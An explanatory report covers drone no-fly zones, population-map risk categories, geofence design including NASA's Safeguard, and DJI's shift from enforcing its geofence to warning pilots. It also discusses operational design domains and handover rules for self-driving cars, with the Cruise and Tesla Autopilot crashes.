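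Both kinds of restriction are legal boundaries and wouldn't physically stop a drone. The FAA states that a restriction wouldn't authorise the site to set up a geofence or interfere with aircraft. The main effect would be to keep law-abiding operators away, which would make the remaining drones more suspicious. That would help guards, but they would have little time to act. A drone flying at 30 metres a second gets from the fence to a storage tank 150 metres inside in five seconds.

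The cost seems modest. In the FAA's scenario, more than 9,000 sites obtain restrictions at a total cost of $21 million to $31 million a year, or at most about $3,400 per site. The main risk is that so many small closed areas together lengthen many delivery and inspection routes, which is a good reason to let identified commercial drones through.

The proposal covers only permanent sites. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the proposal excludes broad areas and temporary events, so the FAA still needs temporary restrictions for these. One such restriction was in place along the Mexican border in October 2026. On a population map, much of the desert there would rank among the safest places in the country to fly, so an operator who checked only the map would miss the restriction. The FAA's fact sheet says that Part 108 operators would have to review current notices before flying,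 as Irish drone pilots already do.

### A platform in the Gulf

Open water is the simplest case for ground risk. In November 2026, Skyways, a Texas company that builds cargo drones, received an FAA waiver for flights to a platform in the Gulf. Over most of a route like this, a failure would usually mean losing only the drone and its cargo.

The platform itself can be densely populated. If 100 people work on a structure 100 metres square, the density is 10,000 per square kilometre, similar to a large city. Under SORA, any drone's ground class would be four higher there than over empty sea. Air traffic also converges there, because helicopters carry crews and supplies to the same platforms. An approach path that keeps the drone away from the helideck and living quarters would improve safety more than another 50 kilometres of empty water along the route.

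It is therefore reasonable to permit these flights case by case before allowing deliveries over cities, but the waiver is weak evidence that the drones are ready for cities. Hundreds of safe crossings would show that the drones can usually reach a platform, but would provide much less evidence about what happens when one fails over a street.

The law also changes 12 nautical miles from the coast. Beyond that, aircraft fly under international rules, which were written with crewed aircraft in mind. One goal for 2026 to 2030 in the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) is to work with the International Civil Aviation Organization on safe drone flights over the high seas.

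### What population maps miss

All these systems require an estimate of how many people are below the drone. A census counts people where they live, so it misses their daily movements. EASA offers a common European map for SORA based on the 2021 census, which was five years old in 2026. Each member state decides whether to accept the map.

LandScan USA is better in this respect. According to ORNL, the Oak Ridge laboratory, it has separate estimates for day and night and for residents, workers, students, shoppers and prisoners. This should capture commuting and school hours, but it is much weaker on what people do by choice. An abstract for a talk on improving LandScan USA at the AAG, the American geographers' association, describes a gap in knowledge about people's movements in public places, such as where they go "when they have nowhere to be."

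Annual averages hide the largest crowds. If the stadium fills ten times a year for four hours each time, it is full for 40 of the year's 8,760 hours. Its average population is then 60,000 × 40 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 274 people, or about 55 in each of the five cells it covers. That would put it in Category 3, where a delivery company needs only a permit. During a match, each cell contains about 12,000 people, nearly five times the threshold for Category 5. The separate ban on flying over gatherings, rather than the category, protects the spectators.

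Maps can also overstate the danger. In *Comments on Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), four associations of American electric utilities (EEI, APPA, NRECA and LPPC) said that LandScan USA had not been updated since 2023 and that it often shows the corridors under power lines as densely populated. They also named three dams in New York State that are in Category 4 but, according to the New York Power Authority, should be in Category 2 or 3.

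The utilities have an interest in looser rules, since over 60% of the infrastructure some of them inspect is in Categories 4 and 5. Some of their examples may not be data errors. A dam with nobody on it belongs in Category 4 if a cell within half a mile contains 100 people. An empty corridor under a power line may also be too narrow to contain a falling drone, which could land 130 metres away in somebody's garden. But their request for a way to correct mistakes is sensible. Without one, a wrong number in a single cell could keep an operator out of a safe place for years.

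Three dams are too few to establish an error rate. To measure one, researchers would have to compare the map's categories with actual counts of people at many places and times. They would need to count overestimates and underestimates separately, because rating a place too high costs money, while rating it too low can put a drone over a crowd. The average error in population wouldn't be enough, because whether an error changes a place's category depends on how close the population is to a threshold as well as on the size of the error.

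ASTM, an American standards body, is drafting guidance on how to adjust for flawed population maps, fly briefly over denser areas and account for shelter. More current data would also help. *Population Density Data*, from CAMARA, a project that develops common software interfaces for mobile networks, describes a service that estimates how many people will be under a planned route during a given period. An operator could use the estimate to delay a flight or choose a less crowded street. The estimate might include the crowd at a Saturday match, but it could still miss a crowd that gathers after the drone has taken off.

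## How does a geofence work, and why did the largest drone maker stop enforcing its own?

A drone will fly through a legal boundary unless the pilot or something on board stops it. A geofence can stop it with a fairly short program that repeats the same steps throughout the flight.

### From a map to a command

Before take-off, the operator or a data service loads the boundary. *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, by Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, describes one example, a prototype NASA geofence called Safeguard. It stores each zone as a polygon, a closed shape with straight sides, with a floor and a ceiling altitude. Each flight has one region that the drone must stay in, which can contain many smaller regions that it must stay out of.

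During flight, the geofence software estimates the drone's position, usually from satellite signals, motion sensors and an altimeter, and tests whether that point is inside the polygon. A common method, *ray casting*, draws an imaginary line from the drone in one direction and counts how many sides of the polygon the line crosses. If the number is odd, the drone is inside.

For example, suppose a U-shaped no-fly zone surrounds a harbour basin that opens to the north. A line drawn due east from a drone over the basin enters the eastern arm of the U and leaves it again, which makes two crossings, so the drone is outside the zone. A line drawn due east from a drone over the western arm crosses the inner edge of that arm as well, which makes three crossings, so the drone is inside.

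The method can go wrong if the line passes exactly through a corner, which the program might count twice or not at all. Safeguard therefore also uses a second method, which calculates how many times the boundary winds around the drone. NASA proved mathematically that many of the program's core functions are correct, and then tested the code on 500 polygons with 200 points each. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the engineers checked that the code and the mathematics gave different results only for points very close to an edge. Errors that small hardly matter, because a drone's estimate of its position may be off by several metres.

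Because a drone can't stop instantly, the geofence also has to predict where it is going and act before it reaches the line.

### How much room a drone needs

Suppose a drone is flying straight at a boundary at 15 metres a second. It takes one second to react and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared. The distance it needs is

15 × 1 + 15² ÷ (2 × 3) = 15 + 37.5 = 52.5 metres.

Allowing 5 metres for error in the estimated position and 5 metres for wind brings the margin to 62.5 metres.

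The margin depends heavily on speed. The same drone would need 190 metres at 30 metres a second, but only about 27 metres at 7.5 metres a second. A fixed margin would be too small at high speed or waste space at low speed, so a good geofence recalculates the margin throughout the flight.

The margin a drone needs also depends on its direction, because only its speed toward the boundary counts. A drone can fly along the middle of a corridor 100 metres wide at 15 metres a second. If it flew across the corridor at that speed, it would need a margin of 62.5 metres on each side, or 125 metres in total, which is more than the corridor's width.

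A fixed-wing drone can't stop in mid-air, so it has to turn away. At 15 metres a second and a bank of 30 degrees, its turning circle has a radius of about 40 metres. With the same delay and allowances, it needs about 65 metres to turn away, plus room to keep circling afterwards.

### Separating the fence from the autopilot

Most drones run the geofence as part of the autopilot. Stevens and Atkins (2016), in *Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System*, point out that this kind of geofence relies on the same hardware and software as the rest of the flight controls. If the autopilot's processor freezes while the drone is heading for an airport, the geofence stops working too. Military aircraft also face this danger. Dill and colleagues cite a Fire Scout, an uncrewed US Navy helicopter, that stopped responding to commands in August 2010 and entered protected airspace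 around Washington.

Safeguard is a separate unit with its own position sensors, designed so that a simple system limits what a complicated one can do. Engineers can check a small geofencing program against aviation standards much more cheaply than a whole autopilot.

In *SAFEGUARD*, Young, Dill and colleagues describe three nested boundaries. The drone must never cross the *hard boundary*. The *terminate boundary* lies inside the permitted area, and its distance from the hard boundary is the farthest the drone could still travel if its motors lost power. The *warning boundary* is further in, at a multiple of that distance that the operator can adjust. Both inner boundaries move as the drone speeds up or slows down.

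When the drone reaches the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the autopilot, which can turn the drone around. If the drone still reaches the terminate boundary, Safeguard treats this as an autopilot failure and uses a separate connection to send a signal that can cut power to the motors or open a parachute.

NASA tested Safeguard on an eight-rotor drone at its Langley centre in Virginia. In one series of flights, the drone repeatedly crossed the boundary while Safeguard was not connected to its controls. Young and colleagues report no missed detections or false alarms. In another test, the drone flew at 8 metres a second towards a no-fly zone above a road junction. Three times it received a warning, stopped and backed away. The team then simulated an autopilot that did not respond to the warnings. Safeguard triggered a landing at the terminate boundary, and the drone stayed out of the zone.

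*Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes a later test in which Safeguard stopped a drone during a real failure. The six-rotor drone was supposed to fly towards the boundary so that Safeguard could cut its power, but it surged upwards when the operator switched on the automatic flight plan. It then went into an emergency landing without holding its position, and an 8-knot wind carried it towards a different side of the boundary. The safety pilot tried to regain control, but Safeguard cut the power first, and the drone fell inside the boundary.

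The drone travelled about 18 metres sideways as it fell, 6 metres more than a simple calculation without wind or other aerodynamic effects would predict. The margin set for this flight allowed for only part of the extra 6 metres. After a second drone fell about 15 metres sideways into a net, the team recommended adding a 10-metre buffer for winds of up to 15 knots.

These results support the design but don't establish how reliable it is. The 2020 programme included 48 flights, but Safeguard sent the command to end the flight in only ten. In six of those, the command switched a small light, in two it cut a dummy wire, and in two it cut power to the motors. A system that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of working ten times in a row.

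Independence also has a drawback. The 2020 version of Safeguard ended the flight if either of its two GPS sources failed or if they disagreed too much. This rule is cautious, but it means jamming could bring down a drone that was otherwise working properly.

### What the drone should do at the line

Hovering is the mildest response, because the pilot can still choose another one. But it needs a working position estimate, and it uses up the battery, so the drone eventually has to come down wherever it is if nobody intervenes. Hovering is a poor choice near a helipad or for a drone with no pilot available.

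Returning to the launch point suits a drone that has strayed but still works. However, a straight line home may cross a hill or a second no-fly zone. If the drone took off from a boat, the boat may have moved, leaving open water at the stored launch point. The software should check the return route against the same map it uses for the outbound route.

Landing immediately makes sense over an empty field, but little over a motorway, a crowd or a lake. A drone can also drift as it lands. Just before Safeguard cut its power, the six-rotor drone was descending at about 2.5 metres a second and moving sideways at 4.5. At those speeds, a descent from 30 metres would have carried it 54 metres sideways.

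Cutting the power stops a drone in the shortest distance, and it works even when the autopilot has failed. In NASA's calculations, a drone falling from 30 metres in a 15-knot wind would land about 20 metres away. But the test drones fell at up to about 17 metres a second, or 60 kilometres an hour. Dill and colleagues consider such a fall acceptable over an uninhabited field, and suggest adding a parachute near people.

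A parachute softens the impact but requires a wider margin. If it slows the fall to 5 metres a second, a drone at 30 metres takes six seconds to come down, and a 15-knot wind can carry it about 46 metres, more than twice as far as it would travel while falling without a parachute. An operator who adds a parachute without moving the terminate boundary may therefore drop the drone on the wrong side of the line.

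No single response is right everywhere, and newer systems choose among several. Ancel (2024) describes an independent NASA monitor that watches for hazards such as a lost control link, lost navigation or an obstacle that is too close. It ranks the available manoeuvres and triggers one, either automatically or through the pilot. This should avoid some bad landings, but it makes the monitor more complicated, and simplicity was the main reason to expect Safeguard to be reliable.

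If the authorities temporarily close an area while a drone is inside it, the drone should normally leave by the shortest safe route, because hovering would keep it in the closed area.

### DJI's fence, from 2013 to 2025

DJI's geofence was simpler than Safeguard but reached far more people. It started in 2013 with no-fly zones around airports, when there were few rules for consumer drones and no regulator required geofencing. *Why Your Drone Can’t Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) explains that the drone compared its GPS position with a map, warned the user through an app and refused to enter restricted airspace.

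After a drone crashed on the White House lawn, DJI added more geofenced zones in 2015 and 2016. The system it announced in November 2015 covered prisons and power plants, and could load temporary restrictions, such as those above forest fires. It also let users with verified accounts unlock some zones by giving a phone number and a credit card, so an airline could use a drone to inspect its own planes at an airport. In the zones that users could unlock, the fence mainly prevented accidental entry and let DJI identify anyone who entered on purpose.

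That year, Senator Chuck Schumer proposed requiring geofencing in every drone sold in the United States, but the bill stalled. DJI kept improving its own system voluntarily. AOPA's *Study finds drones flying into danger* describes new zones shaped like a bow tie, which protected runway approaches more precisely.

DJI then replaced enforcement with warnings in stages. It made the change in Britain and several EU countries, including Belgium, France and Germany, in January 2024. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the remaining EU countries in January 2025. In the United States, DJI turned its no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones" on 13 January 2025 and switched to official FAA data (DJI, 2025). Once users had installed the update, the app warned them about these zones but no longer stopped them from flying there.

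DJI extended the policy to all its remaining markets on 17 November 2025 (DJI, 2025). Farm drones were to follow from December, and the service that handled requests to unlock zones was to close in early 2026.

### The company's reasons and its critics

DJI defended the American change in a post the same week. It mainly argued that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, so the operator should decide whether to make it. It also pointed out that no regulator had made geofencing compulsory in more than a decade. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* reports that the FAA confirmed it does not require geofencing from manufacturers. Regulators had instead chosen tools such as Remote ID, a broadcast signal that identifies a drone as a number plate identifies a car.

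The practical complaint was that pilots had to get permission twice. Near many American airports, a pilot can get FAA approval almost instantly through an automated system called LAANC. But the pilot then also had to apply to DJI and wait for a person to review the request. DroneDJ's *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025) reports waits of hours or days, which could make a drone useless to a rescue team. DJI's zones also followed an international template for airports that didn't always match the FAA's map, so they could block legal flights.

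Some people suspected that DJI was retaliating against American plans to ban its products. The company denied this and said it had meant to make the change months earlier. The denial is fairly believable because the European changes started a year before, although heise's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* leaves the question open.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, was among the critics. He wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). He was especially worried about pilots who know little about airspace. If the drone won't take off, a beginner who has never heard of a restricted zone can't enter one by accident.

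Remote ID doesn't fully replace this protection, because it helps police find a pilot after the drone is in the air. Engadget also notes that users can switch Remote ID off on DJI models under 250 grams, which the old geofence covered. Beginners are most likely to buy these drones.

Companies that sell drone detection equipment also predicted more incidents. They may be right, but they would profit from an increase. *Dedrone’s Mary-Lou Smulders Discusses the Impact of DJI’s Geofencing Decision*, in Commercial UAV News, quotes a director of one such company, DroneShield, as saying that an increase was certain.

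### The collision near Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, during the wildfires around Los Angeles, a small DJI drone hit a Super Scooper, a firefighting plane that scoops up water. A temporary flight restriction was in force at the time. The collision damaged the plane's wing and grounded it temporarily. A court later sentenced the drone's pilot to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention, and DroneDJ puts the financial penalty at $156,000.

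The crash happened four days before DJI changed its policy in the United States, so it isn't evidence that removing the geofence caused collisions. Some coverage linked it to the new policy anyway.

The collision also doesn't prove that geofencing failed. Hunterbrook notes that geofence updates depended on an internet connection, so the drone may never have received the temporary zone. To tell whether the fence failed, an investigator would need to know which map the drone had stored, whether the pilot had unlocked any zones, and what the app displayed. The collision does show how much damage a very light drone can do in the wrong place, which is a reason to care whether warnings work.

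### Did more drones enter restricted areas?

No published data isolates the effect of DJI's change. The best American evidence predates it. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a university study for the FAA, used Remote ID receivers to track drones from November 2023 to November 2024. The researchers looked for a LAANC approval to match each flight in controlled airspace near three airports. They found no match for 47% of the flights at Daytona Beach, Florida, 68% at Terre Haute, Indiana, and 81% at Columbus, Indiana.

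Some of these pilots may have had another kind of permission that the researchers couldn't see. But the figures suggest that many people flew without approval at a time when DJI, whose drones dominated the sample, still enforced its limits. An earlier study near Daytona Beach, covered by General Aviation News (2020), also found that most of the DJI drones in controlled airspace lacked authorisation.

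DJI's geofence didn't block flights in all controlled airspace. In many places it only gave a warning or let users unlock the zone. AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports* reports that researchers at Embry-Riddle, an aviation university, found geofencing largely ineffective at deterring unauthorised flights unless it imposed strict restrictions. If that is right, DJI removed the effective part of its geofence when it stopped blocking flights and kept only the warnings.

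The ASSURE researchers predicted that incursions would rise after the change, but their data ended before they could check. Counts from detection companies don't show whether the change increased incursions either. Dedrone recorded more than 12,600 violations around American events in 2024, 8% more than in 2023, according to Commercial UAV News' *Why DJI’s Decision to Stop Geofencing Hurts the NFL* (2025). The count was therefore already growing while the limits were still in place. A further rise in 2025 could have come from the same trend, more drones or more sensors.

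DJI said there was no evidence of increased risk in Europe after the first changes there. But its post included no figures, and the lack of evidence means little if nobody looked for it carefully.

The European timetable would have made a good natural experiment. Researchers could have compared incursions in Germany, where the change came in January 2024, with those in an EU country where it came a year later, using the same sensors throughout. Drones from other manufacturers would have served as a second comparison. The study would have needed many airports, because if one airport records 240 incursions a year, a 10% increase is only 24 more, and a difference of that size between two years can easily arise by chance.

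### Enforce or warn?

Whether to enforce a limit or only warn pilots depends largely on who is trying to enter the zone. Suppose 100 pilots a month want to fly near the end of a runway. Sixty don't know about the restriction, 30 have permission, and 10 know the rule and don't care. An enforced limit stops the 60 and some of the 10, but it also holds up the 30. A warning lets the 30 through and does nothing about the 10, so its value depends on how many of the 60 read it and turn back. If 55 do, enforcement adds little, but if only 20 do, the other 40 fly near the runway every month. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured what share of uninformed pilots turn back when warned.

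Punishment deters some of the remaining pilots, but it works poorly on people who don't know they are breaking a rule. During the 2026 World Cup, American police made arrests and seized drones near the venues. Skores (2026), in *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events*, mentions a man charged in Houston who was allegedly trying to film a church. An enforced limit might have prevented his prosecution and reduced the work for police.

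The best argument against enforcement is that it can delay emergency flights. A fire brigade may need to fly in a zone closed because of the fire, and people could die while it waits several hours for an unlock code. Faster unlocking would address most of this objection. The Embry-Riddle researchers recommended linking manufacturers' geofences to the FAA's approval system, so that one approval could also unlock the geofence. Emergency services could receive standing permissions. DJI would have had to pay for such a system while its competitors did nothing, so a regulator that wanted one should have required it from every manufacturer.

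Outdated maps cause problems whether a drone enforces limits or only warns the pilot. If it enforces them, an old map blocks legal flights and still allows some illegal ones. If it only warns, a careful pilot can check the official source and override the app, but a pilot who has seen several false warnings may start to ignore the true ones. Manufacturers can reduce the danger by enforcing limits mainly at take-off, when a mistake only prevents a flight, rather than in mid-air, when it may bring the drone down on someone.

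DJI is right that the operator should remain responsible. An enforced limit can weaken that responsibility if pilots assume that any flight the drone allows must be legal. But operators can remain responsible even when the drone enforces limits, and a fine months after a collision doesn't protect the plane's crew. A reasonable compromise would be to enforce limits in small areas where a mistake could be catastrophic and few people have a reason to fly, such as runway approaches and active wildfires, and to rely on warnings elsewhere.

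That compromise only suits drones with a pilot to warn. An autonomous delivery drone needs enforced limits everywhere, and a way for the authorities to open or close a zone while the drone is flying.

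## How are self-driving vehicles kept to the conditions they were built for?

Like an autonomous delivery drone, a driverless taxi needs enforced limits, but most of them concern driving conditions rather than location. A taxi that can handle a street at noon may be unable to handle it at night in heavy rain.

### Writing down the conditions

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a standard by the engineering association SAE International. As reproduced by BSI, the definition covers a driving automation system "or feature thereof", so one car can have several domains, such as one for a motorway feature that works at up to 130 kilometres an hour and another for a parking feature that works at walking pace.

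A separate standard, ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), gives developers a common way to describe a domain. It covers fixed attributes, such as road types, and changing ones, such as weather and traffic. Developers can include a condition, exclude it, or allow it only in combination with another, for example by allowing rain only at speeds below 40 kilometres an hour.

ISO 34503 also separates the ODD from the *target operational domain*, which is the conditions a vehicle is likely to meet where its operator plans to use it. Suppose a city buys a shuttle that can handle 5 millimetres of rain an hour, but the city gets 20 heavier storms a year. Those storms are in the target domain but outside the ODD, so the operator has to suspend the service 20 times a year or get a shuttle that can handle heavier rain.

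The table sets out a small ODD for an imaginary taxi and tests three journeys against it. The taxi may drive itself only while all four conditions hold.

| Condition | To the station, Tuesday noon | To the airport, Wednesday noon | Home from a concert, Friday 11 pm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the mapped area | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Roads with limits up to 50 km/h | Yes | No, 3 km of expressway at 80 km/h | Yes |
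| Rain up to 5 mm an hour | Dry | Dry | 2 mm at departure, 8 mm ten minutes later |
| Daylight or working street lights | Daylight | Daylight | Street lights |

The taxi can accept the first journey. Because the expressway is on its map, it can reject the second before leaving or look for a route on slower streets. The third journey is allowed when it begins but stops being allowed halfway, so the taxi has to detect the change itself or learn of it from someone else.

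Even the simple rain limit is ambiguous. If 1 millimetre of rain falls in five minutes, the rate is 12 millimetres an hour, but a gauge that reports hourly totals may record only 1 millimetre. The developer has to specify which figure counts, and the taxi needs a way to measure it. CEDR, the association of European road authorities, discusses conditions that a vehicle may not be able to sense. Researchers have built monitors that try to detect changes in conditions from camera images, but if a vehicle can't detect when it has passed a limit, the limit works only if the operator follows it.

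The NDS Association, an industry body for digital maps, proposes that a server help decide where a vehicle may drive itself. The server combines infrastructure data, reports from other vehicles and human judgement to mark each road or lane as allowed or prohibited, and the vehicle only has to look up the result. This turns a contextual zone into a geographic one, which is much easier to obey. But a vehicle that loses its connection must either rely on an old result or stop.

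The table also leaves out fog, floods and broken traffic lights. As with lists of permitted and forbidden places, the developer has to decide whether the taxi may continue in conditions the table doesn't list.

### The taxi and the private car

SAE's levels of automation depend on what the human has to do. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3, the driver can look away but must take over when the car signals. At level 4, the system can reach a safe stop without human help. A level 5 system could drive anywhere, so iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* describes the system's domain as unlimited.

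A robotaxi is usually a level 4 vehicle confined to a mapped service area. Its passengers choose destinations in an app that offers only places inside the area, and the route planner keeps to roads on its map. The company can also take the whole fleet off the road in bad weather. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, paused its San Francisco service during a flash flood warning on Christmas Day 2025.

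The maker of a private car can't restrict where or in what weather the owner drives, such as in another country or a snowstorm. It can only limit when the automated feature operates. Standardland gives the example of a feature for slow traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather and with good lane markings. When the traffic speeds up or snow starts, the feature returns control to the driver and the journey continues.

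This makes the private car more flexible, but its safety then depends on someone who may have been watching a film for the last half hour.

### What happens at the boundary

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets out in detail how a self-driving system hands control back to the driver. It covers level 3 systems that drive at up to 130 kilometres an hour on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and opposing traffic is physically separated. It has applied since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the treaty record (United Nations, 2020).

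When a boundary is known in advance, such as the driver's motorway exit, the car must prompt the driver to take over early enough that it could still stop before the boundary if the driver never responded. It must also prompt the driver as soon as it detects an unexpected change, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings.

After asking the driver to take over, the car keeps driving. Any film on the car's own display stops at once, and within 4 seconds the car must make the request more insistent. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car may begin a stopping manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the first request. It turns on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. If there is a severe failure, it may begin stopping immediately, and it can brake harder at any time to avoid a crash.

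At 130 kilometres an hour, the car travels 361 metres in those 10 seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared takes another 163 metres and 9 seconds. The request must therefore come at least 524 metres before a known boundary. At 60 kilometres an hour, about 200 metres is enough.

After an unexpected change, the car may cover the same half kilometre in conditions its developer never meant it to handle. It can slow down during the 10 seconds, which shortens the distance, but it is generally not allowed to stop. The developer therefore has to leave a margin between the official limit and the point where the system begins to fail. If the cameras stop working reliably at 10 millimetres of rain an hour, the official limit has to be lower than that.

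The driver must also be fit to take over. The car must find at least two signs of this, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the previous 30 seconds. If it can't, it gives a warning and must make the takeover request within 15 seconds. A driver who falls asleep could therefore travel for 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds before the car begins to stop, which is about 2 kilometres at top speed. That delay is acceptable on a clear road that the system can handle, but not if a boundary is 600 metres ahead.

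Ten seconds is probably enough for most people to grab the wheel, but may not be enough for them to drive well. In a simulator study published in 2014, Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after automated driving. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed addressing this problem in newer UN rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the system would hand over control gradually and could take it back if the driver was not controlling the car safely.

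### Why stopping can be dangerous

The stopping manoeuvre ends in a "minimal risk condition", which can still be dangerous. Regulation 157 requires the car to stop where it reduces risk the most in the circumstances, such as on a hard shoulder. If it can't change lanes, it stops where it is, possibly in the fast lane of a motorway.

A lorry approaching a stopped car from behind at 90 kilometres an hour needs about 100 metres to stop, if its driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If a bend hides the car until the lorry is 80 metres away, the lorry will hit it.

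When a self-driving car leaves the conditions it was built for, continuing can be safer than stopping. Suppose, using invented numbers, that heavy rain raises a system's crash rate from one per million kilometres to ten. Driving 2 kilometres to the next exit then carries a 1 in 50,000 risk of a crash. If a car that stops in a live lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit, stopping is 50 times as dangerous. This assumes that the car can still detect the road, and if mud has covered its cameras, it should stop at once.

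Moving to a safer place can also cause harm. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is a sensible response to most collisions, but it had misjudged this one and did not detect that she was underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet and badly injured her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024.

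The UN's new rules use the more accurate term *mitigated* risk condition. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, the rules distinguish features that need a human ready to take over from features that don't. In April 2026, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* proposed clarifying that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe and lawful place after leaving the conditions they were built for. In September, British officials still listed open questions about these stops, including what a feature should do afterwards.

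### What regulators require

The new rules cover automated driving in general, not just motorway systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted them in June. They consist of a global technical regulation, which countries can write into their own law, and UN Regulation 185, which lets countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

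Regulation 185 is not yet in force. It will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of the notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026).

According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft global regulation requires manufacturers to describe the geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and traffic of the vehicle's operating domain. They must then present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free of unreasonable risk. But the draft sets no numerical performance standard, so it doesn't set a limit on how much rain a vehicle may drive in.

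It is reasonable to let manufacturers choose the conditions their cars can drive in, because a car with radar and heated sensors can handle weather that a car with only cameras cannot. But the manufacturer also gathers most of the evidence for those limits, so the approving authority needs enough expertise to notice when they are too broad. When the evidence is weak, the conditions should be restricted further, as the University of York guidance suggests.

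Some places have binding rules or soon will. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, and an amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), covers automated valet parking, among other things. China published a mandatory standard in July 2026 that will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The United States has no equivalent federal rule. NHTSA, its road safety agency, is updating voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027.

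California has long required companies that want to deploy driverless cars to declare their operating domain and certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside it. This limit is enforced, but a company can meet it only as far as its cars can detect where the domain ends.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 ties permission most explicitly to place and conditions. The government can authorise a car's self-driving feature for specified locations and circumstances, such as motorways in daylight, only if the car can drive itself safely and legally in them. An *authorised self-driving entity*, normally the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the car drives.

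The person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for the car's driving while the feature is engaged. That protection ends if the car signals them to take over and they fail to do so in the time allowed. A licensed operator takes on other duties for a driverless taxi, such as dealing with breakdowns. The Act also provides for permits that specify the areas where automated passenger services may run. The government planned to allow pilot services from spring 2026 and to bring in the full system in the second half of 2027.

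### Tesla and the roads with crossing traffic

The British approach puts responsibility for the boundary on the company. Tesla spent years arguing that its drivers should have it.

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on a highway near Williston, Florida, drove under a lorry crossing the road, and the car's driver died. The car was using Autopilot, a level 2 system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. In March 2019, a Model 3 hit another crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, at nearly 70 miles an hour. The driver had switched on Autopilot about 10 seconds before the crash. The car detected no force from his hands on the wheel for the last 8 seconds and travelled about 240 metres in that time.

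Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was meant for limited-access highways. No traffic crosses these roads at ground level, so the system's weakness at detecting crossing lorries mattered less there. But the software did not enforce this limit, so drivers could still turn on Autopilot on other roads.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents but can't regulate carmakers, asked Tesla and other manufacturers in 2017 to add safeguards that confine driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. After investigating the Delray Beach crash, the board found that Tesla's failure to do so had contributed to it, along with the lorry driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention. It also criticised the regulator, NHTSA, for not checking whether manufacturers had such safeguards.

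Tesla told the investigators that such limits do not apply to level 2 systems, because the driver decides where to use them. J3016 doesn't support this, since it defines an ODD for any driving automation system, a term that includes driver assistance. Tesla's legal position was stronger, because no American rule required it to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads. The United Nations regulation on driver assistance also leaves responsibility with the driver.

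There is a reasonable argument for letting drivers choose where to use a system that keeps the car in its lane. Most deaths on rural American roads happen in crashes in which a vehicle left its lane or the road, and the system might prevent some of them if drivers stayed attentive while using it. But a system that works well for weeks gives drivers little reason to keep watching, and the two crashes show how dangerous it is when they stop.

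The technology to limit where a driving system works already existed. General Motors' Super Cruise, launched in 2017, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but works only on highways that the company has mapped. A map-based system can sometimes fail to distinguish a highway from the service road beside it, but it would easily have identified the roads in Williston and Delray Beach.

Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 after a long NHTSA investigation, though it disagreed with the agency's analysis. The software update made warnings more prominent and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It also added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from limited-access highways, but did not block its use there. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was enough, because crashes had continued.

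Tesla also widened the intended domain. Its later system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers through city streets and junctions but still requires a driver to watch. In January 2026, the company stopped including Autosteer as standard on new cars in the United States. Widening the domain is a legitimate solution if the system can handle the new roads, but the driver's supervision then matters more, because city streets have many more situations in which a car could hit someone.

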